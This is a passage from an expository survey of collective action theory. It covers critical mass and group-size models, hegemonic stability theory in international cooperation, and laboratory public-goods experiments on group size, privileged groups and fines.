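On an accelerating curve, each contribution adds more than the one before. In a poor district with little influence at city hall, the first 20 calls about a pothole might raise the chance of repair to only 1 per cent. The next 20 might raise it to 10 per cent, and the 20 after that might alarm officials and raise it to 90 per cent. Nobody has a reason to make the early calls for their direct effect. If all the residents are alike, nobody calls, so there are no calls to free ride on.

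Oliver and colleagues give the example of a homeowner, Jones, who would lose $30,000 if the school closed and has $10,000 to spend. On their accelerating curve, Jones's $10,000 raises the chance of saving the school by only 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to Jones. If nobody else contributes, Jones therefore loses $9,532 by giving the money. Someone would need more than $641,000 at stake for the direct effect to justify the same contribution.

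If Jones's money would lead others to contribute the remaining $90,000, however, the school would certainly stay open and Jones would be $20,000 better off after paying. A few people with large stakes or ample funds can start this process, and each contribution makes the next one more worthwhile. This sense of critical mass is the closest to the one in physics, where enough fissile material sustains a chain reaction. On a decelerating curve, the critical mass provides the good for the others, while on an accelerating curve it pays the start-up cost and the others then join in.

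Jones does not need to predict the others' behaviour if they can all sign an agreement under which everyone pays or nobody does. If the signatories commit $100,000 in total, anyone with more than $10,000 at stake gains by contributing $10,000. If they commit only $80,000, the chance of success is 56 per cent, and only those with more than $17,857 at stake gain by contributing. A treaty that takes effect only when enough countries have ratified it relies on a similar condition.

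Resources matter more on an accelerating curve because a rich member can pay to get past the flat early stretch to the point where money makes a difference. In the simulations, a rich member with a modest interest in the good often had reason to contribute when a poorer member with a stronger interest did not. On a decelerating curve, dividing the same total resources more unequally did not change the average contribution unless the richer members also had a stronger interest in the good.

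Many real efforts pass through both stages. A campaign may achieve little at first, then make rapid progress, then slow down again once most of the good has been provided. The most interested members contribute at the start and others join in the middle. By the end, the people who cared enough to finish the job may have used up their resources. CFC substitutes had a similar start-up cost, because a firm had to do research and build plants before the substitutes could make it easier for countries to cut their emissions.

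The two curves lead to problems that also arise under other aggregation rules. The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn later showed that accelerating curves tend to produce games of trust, like the weakest-link game, and decelerating curves games of waiting, like the best-shot game. The prisoner's dilemma, which Olson's readers often treat as the general case, covers only a fairly small part of the range.

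### How the few find one another

A large group may contain seven people who could buy the program together, but they can't do so if they never meet. Oliver and Marwell thought this would be a serious obstacle if social ties were random. Five people who would each give $1 million to a geology museum might live in the same city for years without learning of one another. But the very rich tend to know other rich people, political activists join the same organisations, and the residents a planned motorway would hurt most live along its route.

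Marwell, Oliver and Prahl (1988), in *Social Networks and Collective Action*, used a computer to simulate 2,794 groups of 400 people and study which kinds of social ties help collective action. Their example was a group of city employees who live outside the city and want an exemption from a new rule requiring them to live in it. In each group, an organiser could approach only people they knew, and had to spend time or money on each person recruited. Those who agreed to take part contributed only if the total would be large enough.

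Having more ties helped and high organising costs hurt, as expected. Unexpectedly, a given number of ties helped more when a few people had most of them. An organiser who knows many people is more likely to know the few who would give most, and can save effort by approaching only those. Nine people are enough to buy the $125 program in the skewed group of 1,000 users, so an organiser who can approach only ten people will still succeed if they know the right nine. Organising costs therefore mattered less in groups whose resources were more unequal. The standardised effect of cost on the total contribution fell from −0.36 in the most equal quarter of the range to −0.18 in the least equal.

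Inequality helped some groups and hurt others. Unequal groups provided the good with certainty more often than groups whose members had equal interests and resources (19 per cent against 11), but they also more often provided none of it (50 per cent against 37). Inequality prevented failure in 31 per cent of the groups whose ties and costs would have led equal members to fail, but 17 per cent of the unequal groups fell short where equal members would have been certain to succeed.

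Marwell and colleagues explain this by comparing what the average member has with what a contribution requires. If a protest takes three hours and the average member has only two to spare, unequal free time will give some people enough, but if everyone already has three hours, inequality leaves some with too few. Inequality can also hinder collective action because the members with the most time or money may not be the ones who care most about the good.

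The model behind these results assumes that organisers know exactly what everybody would contribute, which real organisers do not. An organiser who had to recruit acquaintances at random would gain nothing from a network larger than the minimum needed. The model also leaves out friends of friends, through whom many real campaigns spread.

### Contests between large and small groups

Oliver and Marwell conceded that Olson was right about goods whose cost rises in proportion to the number of users. In *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), Esteban and Ray showed that size can help even when members must divide what they win. In their model, groups compete for a prize, and each group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Members of a group are alike, and each decides how much effort to make by comparing its cost with their own share of the prize.

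The result depends on how quickly extra effort gets harder as a person does more. Suppose a group of 10 competes with a group of 40 for a sum of money that the winners will divide equally. The table shows each group's chance of winning under three assumptions about how hard each extra unit of effort is.

| Cost of an extra unit of effort | Chance for the group of 10 | Chance for the group of 40 |
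|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 80% | 20% |
| Rises in proportion to effort already made | 50% | 50% |
| Rises with the square of effort already made | 39% | 61% |

In the first row, a member of the small group stands to win four times as much as a member of the large one, which gives the small group the advantage. In the third row, that member still tries harder, but extra effort soon becomes very hard to give, while the large group can spread the same effort over four times as many people. Esteban and Ray think extra effort normally does get harder to give, at least for people who contribute time, because each extra hour comes out of a shrinking supply. If the prize is partly public, so that some of its value does not have to be divided, the larger group can have the advantage even when the difficulty rises more slowly.

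Whether members of the larger group end up better off depends on the prize. They end up with less on average when the prize is money to divide, even if their group wins more often, but with more when it is a public good.

This supports Oliver and Marwell's conclusion about size but weakens one argument for a critical mass. Esteban and Ray deliberately leave out members who would provide the good themselves, and their larger groups can still win when identical members each make a small effort. A large group's success is therefore not enough to show that a capable few produced it without evidence of who contributed.

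### When members do not know who should act

Nöldeke and Peña (2020), in *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game*, reach a conclusion closer to Olson's. In their model, all members of a group decide simultaneously whether to pay a fixed cost. Everyone gets the good if enough members pay, but otherwise those who paid lose their money. The number of payers needed is a fixed feature of the good and is a different quantity from Hardin's k, although Nöldeke and Peña use the same letter.

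In one of their examples, six members must pay for the group to get the good, and the cost to each is a fifth of what the good is worth to that person. A member's payment makes a difference only if exactly five others pay, so a member will pay only if the chance of that is at least 20 per cent. The members are identical and cannot agree on who should pay, so each pays with the same probability. In the best outcome they can reach this way, a group of 7 succeeds about 97 per cent of the time and a group of 22 about 47 per cent. With 23 members, the chance that exactly five others will pay is always below 20 per cent, so nobody pays.

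The result holds even if the cost does not rise with size, so it directly challenges Oliver and Marwell's claim. It also applies to goods that one person can provide. If any member can supply the good for a fifth of what it is worth to them, two people who cannot coordinate will get it 96 per cent of the time, and ten people about 83 per cent. The BITNET calculation leaves this out. At a centre with 1,000 users, about ten would be willing to pay the fee, but each might leave it to the other nine. On these figures the chance of a connection would be nearer 83 per cent than 100, which is still far above the 10 per cent at a centre with ten users.

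Oliver and Marwell observed that someone nearly always reports a power cut, even in a large district where each household could leave the call to another. But a call takes little effort, and people are more tempted to wait for others when the contribution is large.

The result depends on the assumption that members cannot tell one another apart. The same game has other stable outcomes in which a particular six members contribute and the rest do not, and the group then gets the good however large it is. Nöldeke and Peña exclude these outcomes to isolate the effect of size. When stakes are unequal, members can use the differences to work out which six should contribute. If one member plainly has far more to gain than the others, they expect that member to act, and that member knows they are waiting. An organiser could also solve the problem by recruiting six members by name. The model thus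 explains why large groups of similar people fail, and it gives a further reason why a group with a few conspicuous members may succeed.

### What the authors later kept and gave up

In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (2001), Oliver and Marwell reviewed how others had used their work. Of 223 articles that cited it, only 19 discussed or used it in any detail. They thought many readers had misunderstood their argument about group size. They disputed Olson's assumption that large groups are generally ones in which nobody can make a noticeable difference, but they had never disputed that people will withhold contributions that make no noticeable difference.

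They also thought that many readers had reduced the critical mass to a threshold beyond which everyone joins in. That fits accelerating curves only.

They stood by the distinction between the two curves and by the claim that relatively small groups are often at the core of collective action. But they acknowledged that no data supported their models in detail. They had found little evidence that people make all-or-nothing agreements like the one Jones might sign. People seem more often to act because they expect their example to influence others. They concluded that "there are no general principles of collective action", because the effect of size or inequality depends on the good and on how people contribute to it.

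Whether unequal resources help collective action depends partly on whether people can contribute only some of what they have. In Oliver and Marwell's models, a rich member with a moderate interest in the good makes a moderate contribution, so unequal resources usually help. In models where each person must give everything or nothing, the same member gives nothing, and unequal resources often hurt. Oliver and Marwell thought partial contributions were more common, though an all-or-nothing model would fit a movement that requires recruits to give up all their possessions.

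The political scientist Susanne Lohmann questioned whether the most committed people matter as much as the theory implies. She studied the demonstrations in Leipzig between 1989 and 1991, using turnout figures and opinion surveys, and argued that protest grew fastest when moderates took part early. Onlookers who see ordinary citizens marching, rather than known extremists, can infer that discontent is widespread. Oliver and Marwell noted that she used her model to interpret the events and did not test it against them. If she is right, the people who start a movement may need to resemble those they hope to attract, and someone with a very large stake could be a less persuasive example.

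HyoJoung Kim and Peter Bearman emphasize influence. In their model, people come to care more about a good when someone they know who cares more than they do contributes, and less when someone who cares less refuses. Collective action occurs only if the members with the most interest in the good also tend to have the most power over others. On this account, a dominant player with little interest in the good does more harm than an equally indifferent but obscure member, because more of the others follow its example.

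## The hegemonic view: one powerful state provides or enforces cooperation

Olson, Hardin, and Oliver and Marwell wrote mainly about members who pay for a good themselves or organise others to share the cost. A powerful state can also lend to weaker states, close its markets to them or threaten them. In the 1970s several American scholars argued that economic cooperation among countries depends on a hegemon, a dominant state that can provide international public goods or make others contribute to them. Robert Keohane, a political scientist who disagreed, named this idea hegemonic stability theory.

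### From Olson's privileged group to a single stabilizer

The economist Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973), a history of the slump that began in 1929, that the world economy needed a country to keep its market open to foreign goods, go on lending abroad during a slump and supply emergency credit in a financial crisis. Britain had played this part before the First World War but was no longer able to, and the United States was able but unwilling. *A Really Big Question* (Cohen 2008) traces the argument partly to Kindleberger's years at the US State Department, where he helped prepare the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe.

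Kindleberger treated a stable world economy as a public good that small and medium-sized countries would free ride on. He concluded that "there has to be a stabilizer, one stabilizer". The countries then form what Olson called a privileged group, with one country in the role of his large property owner.

Kindleberger insisted on a single provider, whereas Olson's theory allows for several members who would each gain by providing the good. His main example also fits Olson's theory awkwardly. The United States had the world's largest economy in 1929 and still did not act, so the explanation must include political willingness as well as a large stake.

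The political scientists Robert Gilpin and Stephen Krasner replaced Kindleberger's public-spirited leader with a self-interested one. Gilpin argued that dominant states build an economic order that suits them, and that it lasts until rising powers expect to gain from changing the rules. Krasner (1976), in *State Power and the Structure of International Trade*, explained why a large, advanced state would want open trade. Trade raises its income, and also its growth as long as it keeps its technological lead. Because it trades a smaller share of its output than small states do, foreign competition disrupts its society less, and it would lose less if trade stopped.

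That last advantage gives the hegemon leverage. Krasner argued that it can offer access to its large home market, withhold grants, or undercut a weaker state's exports in other countries. He thought military force was an inefficient way to change economic policies, and he found it hard to predict how medium-sized states would respond to any of these measures. A threat to close a market is easier to believe than a large member's threat to stop providing a good, because closing the market hurts the smaller country more than the larger one.

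The historical record only partly supported the theory. Krasner's argument fit three of the six periods he examined between 1820 and the 1970s. He attributed some of the mismatches to domestic groups in Britain and the United States that had become strong enough under earlier policies to block a change of course. The economist Barry Eichengreen studied the rise, operation and collapse of three international monetary systems and, as Cohen reports, found evidence both for and against the theory.

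### Who pays under a benevolent or a coercive hegemon

Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, distinguished benevolent and coercive strands of the theory. A benevolent hegemon provides the good and lets others free ride, as in Kindleberger's account, while a coercive hegemon makes them contribute. In Gilpin's version, which Lanoszka (2011) examines in *Beyond Benevolence and Coerciveness*, the hegemon acts rather like a government by taxing weaker states to help pay for the good and distributing the benefits in its own favour.

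Suppose a hegemon and ten other countries want a good whose first four units cost 15, 25, 40 and 70, the same as the first four tax cuts in the property owners' example. Each unit is worth 50 to the hegemon and 5 to each of the others, or 100 in total. If the hegemon acts alone, it buys three units and stops, because the fourth costs more than the 50 it would gain. If it can make each of the others pay 10, it can buy the fourth as well.

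| | Benevolent hegemon | Coercive hegemon |
|---|---|---|
| Units provided | 3 | 4 |
| Hegemon pays | 80 | 50 |
| Each other country pays | 0 | 10 |
| Hegemon's net gain | 70 | 150 |
| Each other country's net gain | 15 | 10 |
| Net gain to all eleven | 220 | 250 |

The benevolent version predicts that the hegemon will carry more than its share of the cost. Smaller countries gain relatively more, and *The lack of a Big Bully* (van Ham, 1992) describes this uneven growth as one reason the theory predicts that every hegemon will decline. The coercive version predicts that smaller countries will bear the cost and the hegemon will keep most of the gain.

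Coercion is harder to recognise than these predictions suggest. The ten smaller countries in the example would rather free ride, but each is still 10 better off paying than going without the good. Lanoszka points out that when weaker states gain on balance, they may pay out of self-interest as much as fear. Consent is just as hard to establish, because a weak state may accept a powerful one's terms only because it has no alternative. Distinguishing coercion from consent requires knowing what the weak state expected to happen if it refused.

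A hegemon's generosity can also have a strategic motive. Webb and Krasner (1989), in *Hegemonic stability theory*, describe a version of the theory in which states may refuse open trade that would make all of them richer, because a rival might gain more and become a military danger. A hegemon can take that risk because its lead is large. After 1945 the United States, like a benevolent hegemon, bore the cost of letting Western Europe and Japan keep some of their trade barriers, but it did so for its own security, to keep them on its side against the Soviet Union.

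### Snidal's critique

Snidal argued that both strands assume that the good is public and that other states cannot act together to provide it. He thought the first assumption limited the theory to certain issues, and the second was likely to fail even on those.

The theory is mainly about trade, which is a doubtful public good because a government can set higher tariffs on goods from a country that keeps its own market closed. The political scientist John Conybeare raised this objection in 1984. Hausken and Plümper (1996) replied in *Hegemons, Leaders and Followers* that open trade is neither purely public nor purely private. Shutting a country out requires monitoring and enforcement, and unless governments pay for these, an open trading system is close to a public good. Conybeare's objection applies less to the ozone layer, because nobody can exclude a country from its protection. The ozone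 agreement's trade restrictions could still deprive non-members of some trade.

The assumption that other states cannot act together matters most when the hegemon weakens. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the hegemon's gain from each unit of the good falls from 50 to 30, while two of the smaller countries grow until they each gain 30 as well. The other eight together gain the remaining 10.

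| | Before the decline, hegemon pays alone | After it, each country acts alone | After it, the three largest share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units provided | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total cost | 80 | 40 | 150 |
| Net gain to all eleven | 220 | 160 | 250 |
| Net gain to the former hegemon | 70 | 20 to 60 | 70 |

Hegemonic stability theory predicts the outcome in the middle column. No country will pay 40 for a third unit that is worth only 30 to it, so the supply falls from three units to two. But each unit is worth 90 to the three largest countries together, which is enough to justify a fourth. If they split the cost of all four units equally, each pays 50 and gains 70 net. These three countries can now fund a fourth unit by themselves, whereas before the decline the hegemon would have needed help from at least five of the ten small countries.

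The eleven countries together gain 30 more than before, and one country no longer pays for everybody. Snidal, who regarded hegemonic stability as a special case of international cooperation, likewise concluded that a hegemon's decline could make the outcome better for the group and more fairly distributed. In the example, however, the total rises only if the hegemon was benevolent. A coercive hegemon already achieves a total of 250, so its decline changes only how the countries divide the gain.

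### Whether a small group can take over

Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal's conclusion but thought his argument for it was ill-founded, so they built another model to support it. In their model, even the hegemon may gain from its decline. This could happen in the example if the hegemon's gain per unit fell only to 36, the two rising countries gained 27 each, and the three divided the cost in proportion to their gains. The former hegemon would then pay 60 and have a net gain of 84, compared with 70 when it was dominant.

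The three countries still face a collective action problem. In the version where each gains 30 per unit, suppose one refuses to pay and the other two together buy three units. The country that refused gets 90 without paying, more than the 70 it would get by paying. It does worse only if its refusal ends the arrangement, since it then gets at most 60. The group therefore relies on a threat by the other two to stop cooperating, which they may not want to carry out.

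*Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (Gowa 1989) defends the hegemonic theory, partly on the grounds that its critics overstate their case. Gowa argues that the assumptions they attack stand for real obstacles to free trade. Each state's best policy depends on what others do, and no state is fully informed about the others. Hausken and Plümper, drawing on her article, add that enforcement itself becomes a public good when it is costly. Each member of a small group would prefer that another member do the punishing, whereas a hegemon has no one else to rely on.

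Critics also questioned whether a hegemon would want free trade. A large country buys so much that it can push down world prices by taxing imports, and it may profit from doing so. According to *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008), Gowa replied that concern for its long-run reputation could restrain a hegemon. Gowa herself criticized the theory for neglecting the politics of trade between states that have no authority above them.

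Keohane argued that institutions can do much of what others had assigned to a hegemon. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, observed that the theory covers only the supply of regimes, the shared rules and expectations that govern an area such as trade, and not why states want them. Regimes make agreements easier to reach and other states' behaviour easier to predict, and these benefits remain when the hegemon weakens. This could explain why regimes often change long after the distribution of power does, which the theory does not explain.

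Keohane wrote in *After Hegemony* (1984) that hegemony often plays an important and even crucial role in creating regimes. According to Van Ham, Keohane and Joseph Nye argued that a regime might survive its founder's decline because the founder's interests have by then become so entangled with those of other members that leaving would hurt it. The founder may also lack the power to build a replacement.

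The decades after 1970 tested these ideas less well than either side expected. Webb and Krasner found that the American share of output in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell from 57.7 per cent in 1953 to 40.4 per cent in 1970, but was still 39.8 per cent in 1986. International trade kept growing faster than output. Cooperation had outlasted the period of greatest American dominance, but the United States was still by far the largest economy, so it is hard to say whether institutions had replaced a hegemon or merely helped one. According to Cohen, Keohane later conceded that the title *After Hegemony* was premature. Bailin (2001) argues in *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* that a group of great powers took over the hegemon's role in the mid-1970s.

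### Why a stronger leader may have fewer partners

Stone and colleagues brought the two sides of this debate into one model, in which countries decide again and again whether to contribute to a public good. In each round the hegemon names a coalition and demands a level of effort, a, which it and all the other members are supposed to make. A country of size w then produces

w × aᵇ

of the good at a cost of aᶜ, where b is less than 1 and c is more than 1. Extra effort therefore yields less and less while costing more and more. All countries enjoy the total equally, including those outside the coalition, but a large country produces more of it for the same effort.

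No country in the model, including the hegemon, would gain by contributing alone, so the group is not privileged in Olson's sense. Countries contribute because they expect to meet again. If a country contributes less than the hegemon demands, all countries stop contributing for a fixed number of rounds and then resume.

This threat works poorly on small countries. A small country's effort adds little to the total, so a country that withholds it avoids the burden and loses little until the punishment begins. The more effort the hegemon demands, the larger a country must be to be better off contributing. The hegemon must also be willing to carry out the threat. If it would be worse off halting everything than carrying on without one small member, that member can leave without fear of punishment.

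In one of their worked examples, a hegemon of size 0.86 deals with five countries of sizes 0.85, 0.75, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.02. It can keep all five only if it demands an effort of no more than 13.89. If it leaves out the smallest, it can demand 14.98 from the rest, and the total amount of the good rises from 23.79 to 25.12. The hegemon's own payoff rises only slightly, from 7.955 to 7.958, but that is enough to make the narrower and deeper agreement its best choice. With other combinations of sizes, the hegemon does best by keeping everyone.

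Since no rule holds for every combination, Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of randomly drawn sets of countries. They varied the hegemon's size from about a third to half of the combined size of the others. The table gives the averages, with participation measured by the size of the contributing countries rather than their number.

| | Smallest hegemon | Largest hegemon |
|---|---|---|
| **Many small countries** | | |
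| Effort demanded | 1.80 | 2.86 |
| Share of other countries taking part | 44% | 32% |
| **Fewer and larger countries** | | |
| Effort demanded | 5.04 | 7.40 |
| Share of other countries taking part | 62% | 54% |

A weaker leader tends to choose a broad agreement that requires little of each member, while a stronger leader tends to choose a narrow one that requires a lot. Stone and colleagues conclude that cooperation becomes easier to sustain once a hegemon declines, and that the real puzzle is how cooperation occurs while the hegemon is strong. In their model, this is true of participation, but less clearly of how much of the good is produced. Putting the averages into the formula for output suggests that the largest hegemon's coalition produces over 50 per cent more than the smallest hegemon's, partly because the hegemon is bigger.

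The pattern changes if the hegemon can pay to exclude countries that do not contribute from the benefits. Every country then joins, and a larger hegemon gains more. If exclusion costs too much, a large hegemon has reason to pay for institutions that detect cheating sooner. Earlier detection leaves less time for free riding, so the hegemon can demand more effort without losing smaller members. In this model, large states build institutions to make up for a weakness, since their size makes it hard for them to threaten to stop cooperating.

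Stone and colleagues use this reasoning to explain American policy after 1945. They argue that the United States would have been tempted to deal with its allies one by one, but it needed them to have strong economies against the Soviet Union. Foreign aid is their example of the credibility problem. The United States was almost the only donor in the early Cold War, and it could make its aid conditional on its allies' contributions only after their economies had grown.

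The hegemon faces a trade-off between breadth and depth only if it is limited in how far it can vary its demands between countries. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that if it could set a separate quota for each country, the best agreement would include all of them. They consider this unrealistic because treaties usually apply general rules, such as a ban on CFC production. But the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra time and, later, money, which may help explain how it became both demanding and universal.

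### Telling the explanations apart

A large state may be at the centre of a successful agreement for several reasons. It may be a privileged actor that gains enough to contribute alone, as a benevolent hegemon does. It may be a coercive hegemon. Or it may be the largest member of what Cohen, following Thomas Schelling, calls a k-group, a core with few enough states that each can make its contribution depend on the others'. The table lists what one would expect to observe in each case.

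| | Privileged actor | Coercive hegemon | k-group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before others commit themselves | It already contributes | It threatens or penalises those that hold back | Each member waits for promises from the rest |
| Who pays | Mainly the large actor | Other countries, including some that would rather free ride | The members of the group |
| A small country refuses | The large actor carries on | The small country faces a penalty | The group carries on |
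| Another major country refuses | The large actor carries on | The outcome depends on whether the hegemon can afford to punish it | The agreement may collapse |
| The leading state weakens | It provides less of the good | Others can stop paying | The good survives if the group can still cover the cost |

The timing of a state's cuts is the most useful evidence of whether it is a privileged actor, although a state that makes costly cuts years before a treaty may also hope to set an example. A k-group is more likely to write its conditions down, for instance in a clause that keeps a treaty from taking effect until the main producers have ratified it.

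Coercion leaves less evidence when it succeeds, because a state that gives in to a threat never suffers the penalty. The absence of sanctions therefore does not rule out a coercive hegemon. A more informative test compares countries that depended heavily on the dominant state's market with similar countries that did not. If both groups joined at the same time and on the same terms, the threat probably made little difference.

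One state can also fit more than one column. A privileged actor still gains when others contribute, so it has a motive to threaten them even after making its own cuts. Even if the United States pressed other countries over CFCs, it may have been willing to act without their cooperation. Any gain from its own cuts would also not explain why the others followed.

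## What experiments show about large stakes and group size

In historical cases, researchers can rarely tell what each country stood to gain from a public good, so they tend to infer it from what the country did. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets each player's stake in advance and can change either the stake or the group size while holding everything else constant. Economists have run such experiments since the 1980s, with groups of up to 100 people.

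### The public goods experiment

Each of N players receives an endowment of z tokens and privately decides how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays an amount α to each player, including those who put nothing in. A player who contributes b tokens, in a group that contributes B in total, earns

z − b + αB

Economists call α the marginal per capita return, or simply the return. If α is below 1, a player loses by contributing, because each token contributed brings back less than one. The group still gains if Nα is above 1. Any return between 1/N and 1 therefore creates the same conflict as the two-country game in which a cut cost 6 and gave each country 5. Players usually make the decision ten times with the same group, learn after each round what the group contributed, and are paid at the end.

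A player whose return is above 1 profits from every token they contribute, whatever the others do, and this makes the group privileged in Olson's sense. *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups* (Reuben and Riedl, 2008) compared two kinds of three-player groups, in which each player had 20 tokens. In the ordinary groups, all three players had a return of 0.5. In the privileged groups, one player had a return of 1.5 and the other two had 0.5. The table shows what players would earn in a round.

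| | Ordinary group | Privileged group |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody contributes | 20 each | 20 each |
| One player contributes everything (in the privileged group, the one with the high return) | 10 for that player, 30 for each of the others | 30 each |
| Everybody contributes everything | 30 each | 90 for the high-return player, 30 for each of the others |

Contributing alone costs a player in the ordinary group half their earnings, but it raises the high-return player's earnings from 20 to 30.

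### Groups of 4 to 100 people

Experimenters can enlarge a group while keeping the return per player constant, as with a good that has complete jointness of supply. They can also lower the return as players join, so that more people divide the same total.

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, compared groups of 4 and 10 at returns of 0.30 and 0.75. When the return stayed constant, the groups of 10 contributed no less than the groups of 4, and if anything slightly more. Larger groups contributed less only when the return fell as the group grew.

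Because ten people may be too few to count as a large group, Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994) extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100 in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, using 1,908 students in all. Their laboratories could not seat 100 people, so most of the students logged in over several weeks and earned up to 3 points towards a course grade instead of cash. At a return of 0.30, the groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than the groups of 4 and 10, but at 0.75 size made no clear difference. Three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session contributed more than those that played for course credit.

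Larger groups also had more to gain. At a return of 0.30, each member of a group of 4 earned only 10 cents more per round if everybody contributed everything than if nobody contributed, compared with $14.50 more in a group of 100. Contributions were very uneven, although all players had the same incentives. In the last round, 39 per cent of players in the groups of 100 with a return of 0.30 were recorded as contributing nothing, partly because anyone who missed a round was counted as a free rider, while another cluster gave everything. A minority can thus bear much of the cost even when its members have no more at stake than the rest.

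A return of 0.30 is still too high to represent a latent group in Olson's sense. Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, came closer by linking four German university laboratories and lowering the return to as little as 0.02. Each student received €1.20 per round for ten rounds. Groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 contributed an average of 22.8 per cent of their money, not significantly different from the 26.9 per cent that groups of 8 contributed with a return of 0.25.

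When the return stayed at 0.04, average contributions rose with group size, from 10.3 per cent in groups of 30 to 15.5 per cent in groups of 40, 20.2 per cent in groups of 60 and 22.8 per cent in groups of 100. This agrees with Oliver and Marwell's view that a larger group does not hurt collective action when extra users add nothing to the cost of the good. The next table uses the same data to compare groups in which each euro contributed paid out the same total, so each member of the larger group got a smaller share.

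| Total paid out per euro contributed | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| €1.20 | 20 members: 12.0% | 60 members: 11.1% |
| €2.00 | 8 members: 26.9% | 100 members: 13.4% |
| €2.40 | 40 members: 19.0% | 60 members: 20.2% |
| €3.60 | 30 members: 25.6% | 60 members: 26.0% |

With the same total divided among more people, the groups of 20 and 60 contributed almost the same amount. But the groups of 8 contributed twice as much as the groups of 100, so Olson's prediction holds in the widest comparison.

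Small changes in the return affected contributions more than group size did. In groups of 100, raising the return from 0.02 to 0.04 increased average contributions from 13.4 to 22.8 per cent. Fifty contributors just break even at a return of 0.02 and twenty-five at 0.04, so the change also cut Hardin's k from 51 to 26. Weimann and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that people contribute more when the benefit of everybody contributing is more obvious. They estimated this from the gap between the return and 1/N, the return at which the group as a whole breaks even. The gap was the best predictor of contributions in most of their statistical tests, but the share of members needed to break even was the best predictor in a few, and the two measures are closely related.

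They also concluded that large groups can provide public goods in the same way as small ones. This fits the first round better than the last. The groups of 100 with a return of 0.04 contributed 39.1 per cent in the first round and 7.7 per cent in the tenth. With a return of 0.02, they fell from 32.1 to 3.7 per cent. By the tenth round, the large groups were not far from the failure that Olson predicted, while the groups of 8 had declined only to 12.6 per cent.

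The groups of 8 also differed from the small groups Olson had in mind, so the experiments test his pessimism about large groups but not his reasons for optimism about small ones. No member gained by contributing alone, members could not talk to one another, and they saw only the average contribution, so they could not tell who was free riding. Weimann and colleagues acknowledge that such games leave out much of what helps real small groups cooperate.

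### When one member gains by giving alone

Reuben and Riedl ran their experiment with 81 people in Amsterdam. In half of the conditions, players saw what each other player had contributed and could then pay 1 token to fine another player 3 tokens. The table gives the averages per round.

| | Ordinary, no fines | Privileged, no fines | Ordinary, fines | Privileged, fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's contribution, out of 60 | 12.63 | 26.04 | 47.19 | 37.08 |
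| High-return player's contribution | – | 17.03 | – | 18.43 |
| Contribution of each other player | 4.21 | 4.50 | 15.73 | 9.32 |
| High-return player's earnings | – | 42.01 | – | 52.38 |
| Earnings of each other player | 22.10 | 28.51 | 23.67 | 24.18 |

Without fines, the privileged groups contributed twice as much as the ordinary ones, but nearly all of the difference came from the high-return player. By the last round, the privileged groups contributed 20.37 tokens, about what they would if the high-return player gave everything and the other two gave nothing. Olson's theory predicts this outcome, including the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The two free riders earned about 6 tokens a round more than they would have in an ordinary group.

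Contrary to the theory, high-return players contributed less than their full 20 tokens, although every token they held back cost them money. They tended to hold back more after rounds in which the others contributed little, which Reuben and Riedl interpret as a form of punishment. Some players thus partly carried out a threat that Olson's theory treats as hard to believe. This did not stop the others' contributions from falling.

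Other experiments suggest that a member who profits from giving sets a weak example. Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2011), in *Leading with(out) sacrifice?*, compared teams in which one member had a stronger incentive to contribute than the rest. In some teams this member still lost by contributing, and in others the member gained. They found that the other members were more willing to cooperate when the strong player was making a sacrifice. Weisser (2011), in *Leading by Words in Privileged Groups*, found that people who cannot communicate may even contribute less when others in the group gain more from the good, but that one-way messages from the main beneficiary still helped.

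A strong member's effect on cooperation also depends on why it is strong. *Heterogeneity and Cooperation in Privileged Groups* (2012) distinguishes between members who value the good more and members who produce more of it per token. Cooperation was lower in groups with unequal valuations than in groups that were not privileged, and higher in groups with unequal capabilities. A more capable member's token raises everyone's payoff by more, while a higher valuation raises only that member's own payoff. On this evidence, a country that can develop a cheap substitute for a harmful chemical should find it easier to win cooperation than one that just has more to lose from the harm.

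### Why fines worked less well in privileged groups

Fines nearly quadrupled contributions in the ordinary groups but raised them by only about two fifths in the privileged ones. When fines were available, ordinary groups contributed 47.19 tokens in total and privileged groups 37.08, but Reuben and Riedl had only six groups of each kind, and the difference was not statistically significant. Ordinary players did give significantly more on average (15.73 tokens) than low-return players in privileged groups (9.32), and this difference was already present in the first round, before anyone had paid a fine.

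High-return players handed out at least as many fines as the others, but took little account of who had contributed less. Low-return players also fined the high-return player early in the game, apparently just for having the higher return. When a player who had contributed nothing was fined, their next contribution rose only about half as much in a privileged group as in an ordinary one. Reuben and Riedl suggest that the players disagreed about what was fair, so those who were fined did not feel they deserved it.

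A simpler reason for resisting is that all of the gain from the other two players' cooperation goes to the high-return player. If the high-return player contributes 20 tokens anyway, the other two earn 30 each whether they both contribute everything or both contribute nothing. This would not be true in every privileged group. If the two had a return of 0.8 instead of 0.5, they would earn 36 each if both contributed nothing and 48 each if both contributed everything, and fines might then work much better.

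In the groups Reuben and Riedl studied, fines helped only the strong player, whose earnings rose by about 10 tokens a round. Each of the others earned about 4 less, and average earnings barely changed. This resembles the outcome under a coercive hegemon, and here too the weaker players did better than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed. Unlike a hegemon, the strong player had no more power to punish than the others.

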